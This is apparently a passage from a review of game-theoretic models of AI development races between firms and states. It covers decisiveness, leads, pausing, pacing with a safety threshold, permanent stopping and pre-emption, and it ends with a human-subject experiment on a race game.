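In some patent races, a small head start ends the contest because the follower quits. Most models of AI races instead assume how much a lead helps a developer win, and their conclusions about safety depend heavily on that assumption.

### When any lead is enough

In the one-stage model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance wins for certain and deploys its AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − η, where η, the enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

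The model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes this one as a special case. If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η and the follower chooses (1 − η)Δ/η. Once the lead reaches η, the leader chooses complete safety.

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%. The follower chooses 0.2, which leaves its performance just behind the leader's. It could overtake by cutting safety a little more, but it would have only about a 20% chance of avoiding a disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win has the same expected payoff, because it gives the follower a 40% chance of receiving 0.5. If the leader were any safer, the follower would overtake it.

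The chance of a disaster is 100% with no lead and 80% with a lead of 0.1. It is zero with a lead of 0.5, because the follower could then win only by accepting at least a 50% chance of disaster, which is no better for it than losing to a safe leader.

Large leads are more common when capabilities vary more. If each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, the equations give these chances of a disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

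| Spread of capabilities, μ | Teams know both capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 19% | 0% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% | 0% |

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak. As the spread grows, these races become rare faster than close races do, which is why knowing the rival's position is the more dangerous condition in the lower two rows. A team that doesn't even know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and at this level of enmity it doesn't take the risk.

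### Decisiveness

The assumption that the better performer always wins leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If the states' performances are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. In the limit of infinite m, any lead guarantees a win, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one.

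Two equally capable states show why decisiveness is usually dangerous. If one of them gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth ηs to it, so it gains mηsε/4. Against this, it wins half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/2. The two effects balance when

s = 2/(mη).

At an enmity of 0.5, both states are therefore completely safe if m is 4 or less. If m is 8, each accepts a 50% chance of disaster. Solving the same model for unequal states gives the following chances of a disaster, again at an enmity of 0.5 and with capabilities known to both sides:

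| Decisiveness, m | No lead in capability | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The last column is an exception. When m is 10, a follower that is 0.5 behind still wins about 16% of the time, so it cuts corners and the leader gives up some safety in response. When any lead wins, the follower has no chance, so the leader has no reason to give up safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, when states do not know each other's capability, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When states do know, the proof covers only the two extremes, and in simulations the risk falls slightly once m exceeds about 20.

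Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's position. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety drastically. In one set of simulations with an enmity of 0.9, the first effect outweighs the second only when m is below about 6. Whether it is safer to keep capabilities secret or reveal them therefore depends on m, which nobody has measured for AI.

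The researchers illustrate the argument with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and taking more risks. A rise in decisiveness could explain this change, but so could the country's recent entry into the war. If decisiveness tends to rise as research advances, a race with many stages could be fairly safe early on and become dangerous near the end. The model can't show this, because m is constant and the states choose their safety level only once.

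It comes closest to a race with stages in an extension where the loser also tests its technology along the way. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, each state benefits less from its own caution. At an enmity of 0.5, states that don't know their own capability then choose a safety level a quarter lower than when only the winner's choice matters, unless they would be fully safe in both cases.

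### When followers take more risk than leaders

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets a follower wait and learn, which these one-stage models don't allow. Two states can each reach three levels of knowledge, and each has a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Only the highest level of knowledge removes the danger of a disaster.

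A follower may then take more risk than it would if it caught up, because it has to use its best technology, which it barely understands. Suppose deploying a basic version fails harmlessly 70% of the time. Deploying it carries a 5% risk of disaster for the follower, but only 1% for a state one level higher. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, and losing the race counts as a loss of e.

A follower that is sure to lose if it waits will deploy when e is above about 0.17. A state that is level with its rival, and has an even chance of winning if both wait, will deploy when e is above about 0.07. When e is between these values, a follower that catches up goes from taking no risk to taking a 1% risk. Above 0.17, catching up reduces the risk it takes from 5% to 1%.

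This example leaves out the leader's response, but the full model has the same pattern over a range of conditions. A close race is safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the follower's technology has a good chance of working. If either is low, the follower holds back until it catches up, and the unequal race is safer. The leader may also take more risk against a reckless follower, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

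The result seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model the race is most dangerous when teams are evenly matched. The results differ because a follower never wins in that model, so its recklessness does no harm, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues a follower can win or cause a disaster from behind. A lead makes the race safer if it leaves the follower no real chance of winning, but may make it more dangerous otherwise.

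### A lead that grows by itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence keeps growing until a rival can no longer catch up. Sytsma models two economies and compares them by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have.

Let T be the leader's advantage in technology and D its advantage in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale. When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has faded, the gaps change at the rates

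dT/dt = λ_T·T + βD, and dD/dt = ρT + λ_D·D.

The terms λ_T and λ_D describe how each gap would change by itself. Imitation and similar forces make λ_D negative. They can make λ_T negative too, but λ_T is positive if better AI directly speeds up its own improvement. The term β measures how much a country learns by using AI widely, and ρ measures how far better AI leads to wider use. The gaps close if λ_T + λ_D is negative and λ_T·λ_D is greater than βρ.

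For example, suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year by itself, so that λ_T and λ_D are both −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, a leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment will be about 5% ahead after seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, it will be about 21% ahead by then and 47% ahead after fourteen years. With feedback this strong, even a 1% lead would grow at the same proportional rate, so no particular size of lead is decisive in this model.

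Sytsma distinguishes four regimes by whether investment responds quickly or slowly and whether a hardware shortage limits deployment. When hardware is plentiful and investment is slow, the income gap still grows, but later. A hardware shortage holds the leader back at first, but the leader can use its extra income to build capacity faster than its rival and turn the shortage into an advantage.

In 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, the gaps between leader and follower tended to close in only about 20% to 24% of cases, whether the head start was three months or two years. The length of the head start had more effect on how far the leader pulled away. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of cases after a three-month head start and in 62% after a two-year one.

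These shares depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In 96% of the cases that reached the 100-fold gap, λ_T was positive, meaning that better AI directly sped up further improvement. Sytsma drew λ_T evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which makes it positive in about five cases out of eight. A range with fewer positive values would have produced fewer extreme leads. The equations also assume that catch-up forces do not strengthen as the gap widens, although a follower with more to copy might well catch up faster.

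Whether a follower can still recover depends on what drives the gap. Sytsma tests a package of measures that slow the leader's research and its access to hardware, starting when the leader's income is five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevents a 100-fold gap in about two-thirds of cases where λ_T is negative but only 6% of cases where it is positive. Countries in the model don't choose between safety and speed, and they are assumed to deploy AI reliably, so the model can show when a race is effectively over but not how dangerous it was.

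### Racing or pausing

A state that is ahead might use its lead to pause. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It assumes that pausing is completely safe and that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

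The more capable state is more likely to win, under the same kind of formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use. Racing while the rival pauses adds 0.15 to a state's capability. The winner's advantage, W, measures how much better it is for a state to win safely than for its rival to do so. It ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing completely, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

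Their formulas give the following results if the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, and decisiveness is 10:

| Lead in capability | Leader's best choice | Follower's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do what the rival does | Do what the rival does | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | Do what the rival does | Race | Both race |
| 0.2 | Pause | Race | Only the follower races |

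A small lead is worse than none here. It makes the follower less likely to win if both pause, so the follower races. The leader is not far enough ahead to pause while the follower races, so it races too. Once the lead exceeds about 0.17, slightly more than the follower can gain by racing, the leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does. The follower still races but wins only 38% of the time, so the chance of a catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%.

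If a catastrophe were instead five times as bad as a win is good, a lead of 0.1 would be enough to make both states pause. A smaller advantage for the winner (W) also favors a pause. When a catastrophe is only as bad as a win is good, two evenly matched states always race if the winner takes everything, but a joint pause becomes an equilibrium if W is 0.7.

Roussel and colleagues also find that technological uncertainty favours a pause, and they interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their equations, however, one of the two states always wins. The uncertainty parameter measures how much luck affects who wins, which is the inverse of decisiveness, so the result agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about decisive races. It doesn't show what states would do if they thought that nobody might succeed.

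### How diffusion wears a lead away

A leader that pauses also needs to know how long its lead will last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. The second process, diffusion, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with four-fifths of its progress coming from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower starts at full speed but slows down as it has less left to copy. Near the end, it depends almost entirely on its own research and moves at a fifth of its original speed. It takes about 12 months to catch up, compared with six for a follower that kept pace through its own research alone. The same lead in months can therefore allow pauses of very different lengths.

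That time shrinks if computing power keeps growing during the pause, even though the gap in capability stays the same. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly restarts during a joint pause needs 12 months to catch up if it restarts at the beginning, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two.

A leader that is overtaken can still win, though. If the follower in this example restarts at once and the leader waits out a full three-year pause, the follower passes the leader but then has nobody to learn from. Because the leader's own research is much faster, it still reaches the final level of AI first. A brief period in second place is decisive only if the follower can use its advantage before the leader passes it again.

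Gan varies how large a lead would be decisive between two equally capable countries. In the example, a joint pause is workable only while a cheat would need at least 6.9 months to gain such a lead, because faster cheating would require more monitoring than the countries are willing to pay for. If a lead of six months' progress at the original full speed is decisive, no pause is workable. If the decisive lead is 12 months' progress, a pause is workable for about a year, and if it is 18 months', for nearly two. These figures depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, but it makes sense that a pause would stay workable for longer when a small lead does not settle the race, because countries have more time to respond to cheating.

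### How a decisive lead can shorten a race

None of these models varies the number of stages, so they do not directly show how a decisive lead interacts with race length.

| Model | How a lead settles the race | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The better performer always wins | One |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A better performer is more likely to win | One |
| Stafford and colleagues | More knowledge allows safer or more powerful deployment | Always three levels of knowledge |
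| Sytsma | Feedback becomes stronger than catch-up | Continuous progress over 20 years |
| Roussel and colleagues | A more capable state is more likely to win | One |
| Gan | A country gains a lead of a chosen size | Continuous progress between two milestones |

Gan varies how many months the race would take at full speed and finds that this hardly affects how long a workable pause can be.

When a large enough lead settles a race with many steps, the winner can be decided long before the finish. Suppose each step is equally likely to go to either of two developers, and the first to lead by k steps is certain to win, though the remaining steps must still be completed. If the two start level, they take k² steps between them on average before one has that lead. A decisive lead of three steps therefore takes about nine steps on average to arise, whether the race has a hundred steps or a million.

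In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe developer with a speed advantage of 1.5 gains half a step per round on a safe rival. If a lead of 50 steps were decisive, the unsafe developer would have it after 100 rounds, less than 0.02% of the way through the million-step race.

A decisive lead would turn a long race into a short one only if the winner received the prize of 10,000 as soon as it gained that lead. The prize would then be worth 100 per round, far more than the step benefit of 4, and the incentive for speed would be as strong as in a short race. If the winner had to finish the remaining steps first, market income would still determine which strategy earned more.

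If a developer needed a lead of several steps to win the whole prize, retaliation would also work better, because an unsafe developer never gets more than half a step ahead of a conditionally safe rival.

Once a lead is decisive, the leader has less reason to cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader becomes completely safe, and in Roussel and colleagues' model it pauses. Extra steps after that could therefore be fairly safe, provided that both the leader and the follower know the lead is decisive. The danger would be greater earlier. Stafford and colleagues expect corner-cutting to peak around the point where a follower is about to give up, because a little more speed then makes the most difference to whether the race continues.

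## Races with no fixed last stage

Most of the races described so far end when one developer takes a final prize. Without such an ending, developers keep competing, and each can speed up or slow down in response to the other. This may make restraint possible, depending partly on whether they can foresee a last round.

### Why a known last step undoes restraint

Suppose two developers play a prisoner's dilemma for exactly ten rounds, choosing in each round to race or hold back. A developer gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. In the tenth round, their choices can't affect any later round, so both race. Both can foresee this, so holding back in the ninth round gains them nothing in the tenth, and they race in the ninth too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. Each developer ends up with 20 points, although it would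 have had 30 if both had held back throughout.

Now suppose the game has a random ending, with ω again the chance of another round. Each developer holds back until the other races, and from then on it races in every round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A developer that always holds back expects 3/(1 − ω). One that races at once gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, or 4 + 2ω/(1 − ω) in total. Holding back is at least as good when

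3 ≥ 4 − 2ω, or ω ≥ 1/2.

A game that lasts two rounds on average can therefore sustain restraint, while a game of exactly a thousand rounds can't.

The result holds only if developers notice racing quickly. If a developer can race for k rounds before its rival reacts, the requirement on ω becomes ωᵏ ≥ 1/2. With a delay of three rounds, the game must last about five rounds on average, and with a delay of twelve, about eighteen. The threat to race in response must also be credible, which it is here because racing is the best reply to racing. Finally, cheating must not decide the race, as it does in the 100-step race of Han and colleagues. One unsafe round there gives a developer a lead that a conditionally safe rival never closes, so a random ending would not sustain conditional safety.

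When all these conditions hold, a random ending makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two developers who expect each other to race will still race.

The argument from the last round also depends on racing being the only equilibrium in that round. If the last round is a stag hunt, each developer prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so restraint can last to the end. The last round can be a stag hunt when a disaster would hurt both developers.

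### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when the prospect of future racing can restrain two AI firms. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, measured in years of full-speed work. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

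There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits permanently. The risk per year either stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold.

The model has no final prize. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. They discount future profits at rate r.

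For example, let α be 40% a year, β 20% and r 30%, and let safety advance at half the firms' full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both keep level with the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by 10% a year. Racing therefore adds ten percentage points of growth, so the pair do better by racing only if the risk above the threshold is below 10% a year.

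A firm that takes its rival's speed as given sees a larger gain. Moving from half speed to full speed adds 20 percentage points to its own growth, so racing is its best reply to a racing rival as long as the risk is no more than 20% a year. In general, the two cutoffs are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The table gives three cases from the example. In each, risk is constant above the threshold and both firms start at the threshold. Values are in years of current profit.

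| Annual risk above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5.0 | Pacing |

If risk grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make joint racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing risk.

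In the middle case, both firms prefer pacing, and each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing. The logic is the same as for a random ending, except that pacing doesn't require a minimum chance of another round, because each firm sees its rival's speed immediately and a firm that cheats gains no head start.

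The table's claim that firms must race at low risk assumes that their strategies depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold. If strategies can also depend on past behaviour, Fudenberg and Koh need an additional condition on discounting to prove that joint racing is the only outcome. In the example, at a risk of 5%, the discount rate must exceed 95% a year to meet this condition. If firms are more patient than that, the proof does not rule out one firm building up a large lead.

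### How the leader and the follower pace

The pacing profile also specifies what the firms do when one is ahead. The follower always races, which adds no risk because only the more capable firm's position creates risk. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. That distance can be zero, and some leaders never pause.

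Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold and keep pace with it if they are at it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they keep racing.

That last rule follows from the assumption that existing technology stays dangerous during a pause. In the example, when the annual risk is 15%, level firms pause only if safety will catch up within about a year. If it will take longer, they race forever, because pausing would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to the danger.

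A leader that paces, staying exactly on the safety threshold as the threshold moves, loses its lead because the follower catches up. At a risk of 15%, the leader accepts this if its lead is smaller than about a year and a half of full-speed progress, and prefers to race if its lead is larger. A larger lead can therefore make the leader more dangerous here, whereas it makes the leader safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. At a risk of 25%, the leader paces whatever the size of its lead.

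If the risk is constant, a leader above the threshold either pauses immediately or never pauses. If the risk starts at zero and rises with distance, the leader may race a little further before pausing, because the extra danger is small at first.

Slowing down is worthwhile only if it leads to a better situation afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the threshold stays on it as it moves until the rival catches up, and then both firms race. The leader's payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start, because it gave up its lead for a short period of safety. The slowdown would be worthwhile if the rival joined it in pacing afterwards.

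Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. These equilibria arise when a firm's own growth rate exceeds the discount rate and the risk combined. Firms that cooperate successfully may therefore still take some risks.

### Faster safety, patience and hidden progress

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by staying level with a faster-moving threshold. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed in the example instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall from 10% and 20% to 4% and 8%. Pacing would then be possible at a risk of 5%, where previously the firms raced. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which makes pacing harder to sustain, but Fudenberg and Koh show that this effect never outweighs the first in their model.

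Even very fast safety progress may not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Suppose the annual risk is zero at the threshold and rises by less than four percentage points for each year of full-speed progress above it. In the example, joint racing then remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, because firms that advance only slightly faster than safety take a long time to reach dangerous levels of risk.

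Patience has no effect on the cutoffs if the risk above the threshold is constant. If that risk rises with distance, more patient firms have more reason to pace, because they give more weight to the danger that a long race creates later.

Firms may also have capabilities that their rivals can't see. In an extension, an internal model becomes public only after a fixed deployment lag, and it creates profit and risk only from then on. A firm can race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival reacts, the firm has a lead that it will keep. For the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium:

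| Annual risk above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

The lag matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because even a small secret lead is then enough to make racing the better choice. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

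In the model, the safety threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can wait for safety but can't contribute to it. This leaves out the choice between safety and speed that is central to Han and colleagues' work. The model also assumes that firms know how risky each position is. If they disagreed about whether the annual risk was 5% or 15%, one would see no alternative to racing while the other hoped to pace.

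### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed, each deciding only when to stop for good. The paper treats stopping as permanent because a firm that dissolves its teams and infrastructure may find them too expensive to rebuild. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, but a rival that continues will take some of that income.

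The danger also differs in that it comes from pushing the technology further, as if a disaster would occur at some unknown level of capability. Once both firms have stopped, no danger remains.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They go no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would make no more progress. That belief is the most optimistic one a firm can have about its competitive position, so a firm that would stop even then has no good reason to continue.

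In a numerical example from the paper, rivalry separates the bounds. Each firm's prize grows by 30% with each year of its own progress, and its market share depends on how far ahead it is. When firms are level, the gain in market share adds another 50 percentage points. The annual risk of disaster starts at a rate of 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40% per year of progress. A firm continues as long as its proportional gain in profit exceeds this risk. The ceiling is at about 3.5 years of progress, and the monopolist's stopping point is at about 1.9. If market shares didn't depend on technology, both bounds would be at 1.0.

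A ceiling on progress does not make the race safe. In this case, the chance of a disaster is about 44% before the technology reaches the monopolist's stopping point and 78% before it reaches the ceiling. The bounds show only where the firms' private gains stop justifying the danger. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values for illustration.

The proof that neither firm passes the ceiling uses backward reasoning, which here favours restraint. Suppose one firm has stopped and the other reaches the ceiling. Going further is not worth the risk, so the second firm stops too. If both are still active at the ceiling, each knows that the other will stop once it sees its rival stop. Stopping therefore ends the danger and keeps the rival from advancing, which is better than anything a firm could get by continuing. Players in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma also reason backwards, but they start from a round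 in which both race, rather than from a point at which a firm left on its own would stop.

The firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it, with one firm accepting second place.

The result depends on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also analyse a version in which the risk stays at its highest level after both firms stop, so stopping only prevents further increases. With the numbers above, the proportional loss from additional risk never exceeds 40%, while the gain from progress when the firms are level is 80%. Their condition for a ceiling is therefore never met, and the model gives no upper bound on how far the firms go.

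### What pushes firms past the ceiling

A firm that stops may have to wait before its rival finds out. Meanwhile the rival keeps advancing, takes some of the first firm's income and prolongs the danger. If detection is slow enough, no firm wants to stop first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium even though it makes disaster certain.

The payoffs determine how slow detection must be for endless racing to sustain itself. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a year as the unit of time, the average detection delay must be at least 15 years. The disaster risk in that example is very high, about 63% a year. If it were 39%, roughly the lowest level at which their formula applies, the minimum delay would be five years.

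Shorter delays still do some harm. Each firm wants both to stop but would rather stop second, because the second to stop ends up with better technology. Economists call this a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, firms' average overshoot of the ceiling is at most of the same order as the average delay.

Doubt about the rival is the other force. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. In the example with a 63% annual risk and an average detection delay of two years, the outcomes are:

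| Chance each firm gives to its rival being rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms either stop at once or race forever |
| Above 17% | Rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

If each firm thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational, for instance, the probability that two rational firms both race forever is at most about 4%. So only extreme distrust makes ruin inevitable in this example. But the example assumes an annual risk of 63%, which gives firms a strong reason to try stopping. At an annual risk of 45%, both firms would always race if each thought its rival had less than a 38% chance of being rational.

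Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is low. A firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and faster detection makes this more attractive. Suppose, in the more dangerous example, that each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years. If the delay is between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will respond so soon. A monitoring agreement that shortened the delay from three years to one would therefore do harm in this case, but only because the firms distrust each other almost completely.

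### When a shared disaster cancels out

Both of these models make a shared disaster a reason for restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, q the chance that the system is safe and H the harm that each player suffers if it is not. The expected payoffs are:

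Leader: qV − (1 − q)H − I

Follower: −(1 − q)H

Because the harm H appears in both lines, a player prefers to lead whenever qV exceeds I, however large H is.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80% and the harm is 200. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 62.5. The paper calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. At a prize of 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower to lose 40, so each tries to be the leader.

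Doubling the harm to 400 moves the upper threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5. The suicide region widens, but players don't deploy any earlier. More of the deployments they would have made anyway now have a negative expected value.

The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so the harm of a war counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only above 62.5, and that threshold would rise with the harm of a war.

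The size of the disaster is irrelevant to a player's choice only if the rival is certain to deploy when the player waits, with the same chance of a disaster. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability x, and that otherwise nobody would deploy and both would get 0. At a prize of 50 and a harm of 200, a player prefers to deploy only if x is above 25%. With a harm of 400, x must be above 62.5%, and with a harm of 2,000, above 92.5%. If there is any doubt that the rival would deploy, a large enough harm will deter the player from deploying.

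The rival faces the same decision, so its behaviour should be derived from the model rather than assumed. At a prize of 50, a player that expects its rival to wait also prefers to wait, since deploying would leave it 10 worse off. The game then has one equilibrium in which both deploy as soon as they can and another in which both hold back, like the middle case of the pacing model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the race as a choice between cooperating and defecting and find that cooperation can be stable when the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. The paper argues that their model describes the situation before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. Rivals may behave this way in some races, but that doesn't follow from the disaster being shared.

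The paper also compares leading and following at the same date, even though it assumes that the chance of safety grows with the time spent on research. The comparison therefore leaves out a possible benefit of waiting, that whoever deploys later may do so more safely.

If players disagree about whose system is safer, the harm no longer cancels out, and it makes the race worse. A player that puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70% expects to gain an extra 20 from deploying first when the harm is 200. This is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The extra gain grows with the harm, so a player that fears a larger disaster considers it more urgent to win.

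The paper suggests two remedies. The first is for a regulator to require developers to post capital, which they would forfeit if they deployed without independent safety certification. This cost falls on the leader alone, so it doesn't cancel. The liability would have to be twice the harm to each player to make a developer as cautious as the two players' combined interest requires. According to the paper, no developer could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, although smaller sums would still raise the threshold for deployment. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, giving the follower about 44% of it would have the same effect as the full liability.

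A smaller disaster that served as a warning would have little effect in this model, because it would raise players' estimates of a harm they already ignore. But if the rival's deployment is uncertain, a warning could have a large effect by making each player less sure that the other will deploy.

### What takes the place of the number of stages

None of these models has a race length W, and each has something different in its place.

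| Model | In place of the number of stages | What a firm chooses | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Distance above the safety threshold | Its speed at every moment | When safety catches up |
| Permanent stopping | The point where firms stop | When to stop | When both have stopped |
| Pre-emption | The date of deployment | Whether to deploy first | When a deployment proves safe |

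In the pacing model, two firms that have competed for ten years face the same choice as two that began yesterday if the gap between them and their distance above the threshold are the same. Firms that are level with each other may wait for safety when they are near the threshold but race when they are further above it. A race could therefore become harder to slow down as it goes on, but only because the firms had advanced faster than safety had, not because they were nearing a finish.

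When stopping is permanent, the length of the race is a result of the model. More rivalry lengthens the race and more danger shortens it. Han and colleagues instead take the number of steps as given and derive behaviour from it.

The pre-emption model comes closest to a one-stage race. It has a single decisive act, and time matters only because the prize may grow and safety research may advance before that act. Players have no later rounds in which to reward or punish each other, so they cannot use the threat of punishment that sustains pacing.

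An AI race could combine these features. Firms might compete for years with no end in sight, then approach a system whose deployment would settle the race. If they knew when that system would arrive and expected everyone to race for it, the argument from the ten-round game would apply, and the firms could abandon restraint well before it existed. Pacing would be easier to sustain if no firm could tell which system would be decisive, or if the firms had agreed in advance to share its earnings.

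## Experiments with people and with language models

Theoretical models derive behaviour from payoffs, but people may behave differently. In two studies from 2026, people and language models played the same small race game. Neither study varied the length of the race, but the predicted effect of length can be calculated from the game's payoffs.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each played the part of a company and raced against one other participant. The moves and prize were the same as in the six-step race, and 100 points were worth £2. In each round, two safe players again earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was safe, that player earned 0.6 and the other earned 2.4.

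Races ended at random after at least five rounds, with an expected length of nine, though the instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten. The 173 races lasted 9.6 rounds on average.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk was proportional to the share of rounds that player had played unsafely. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for instance, a winner who played unsafely in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. After each round, players could see both sides' moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

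### Higher risk, same behaviour

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they acted unsafely.

The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. A test of this difference over all rounds gave a p-value of 1 after correction for multiple comparisons. At a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who chose unsafe development 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

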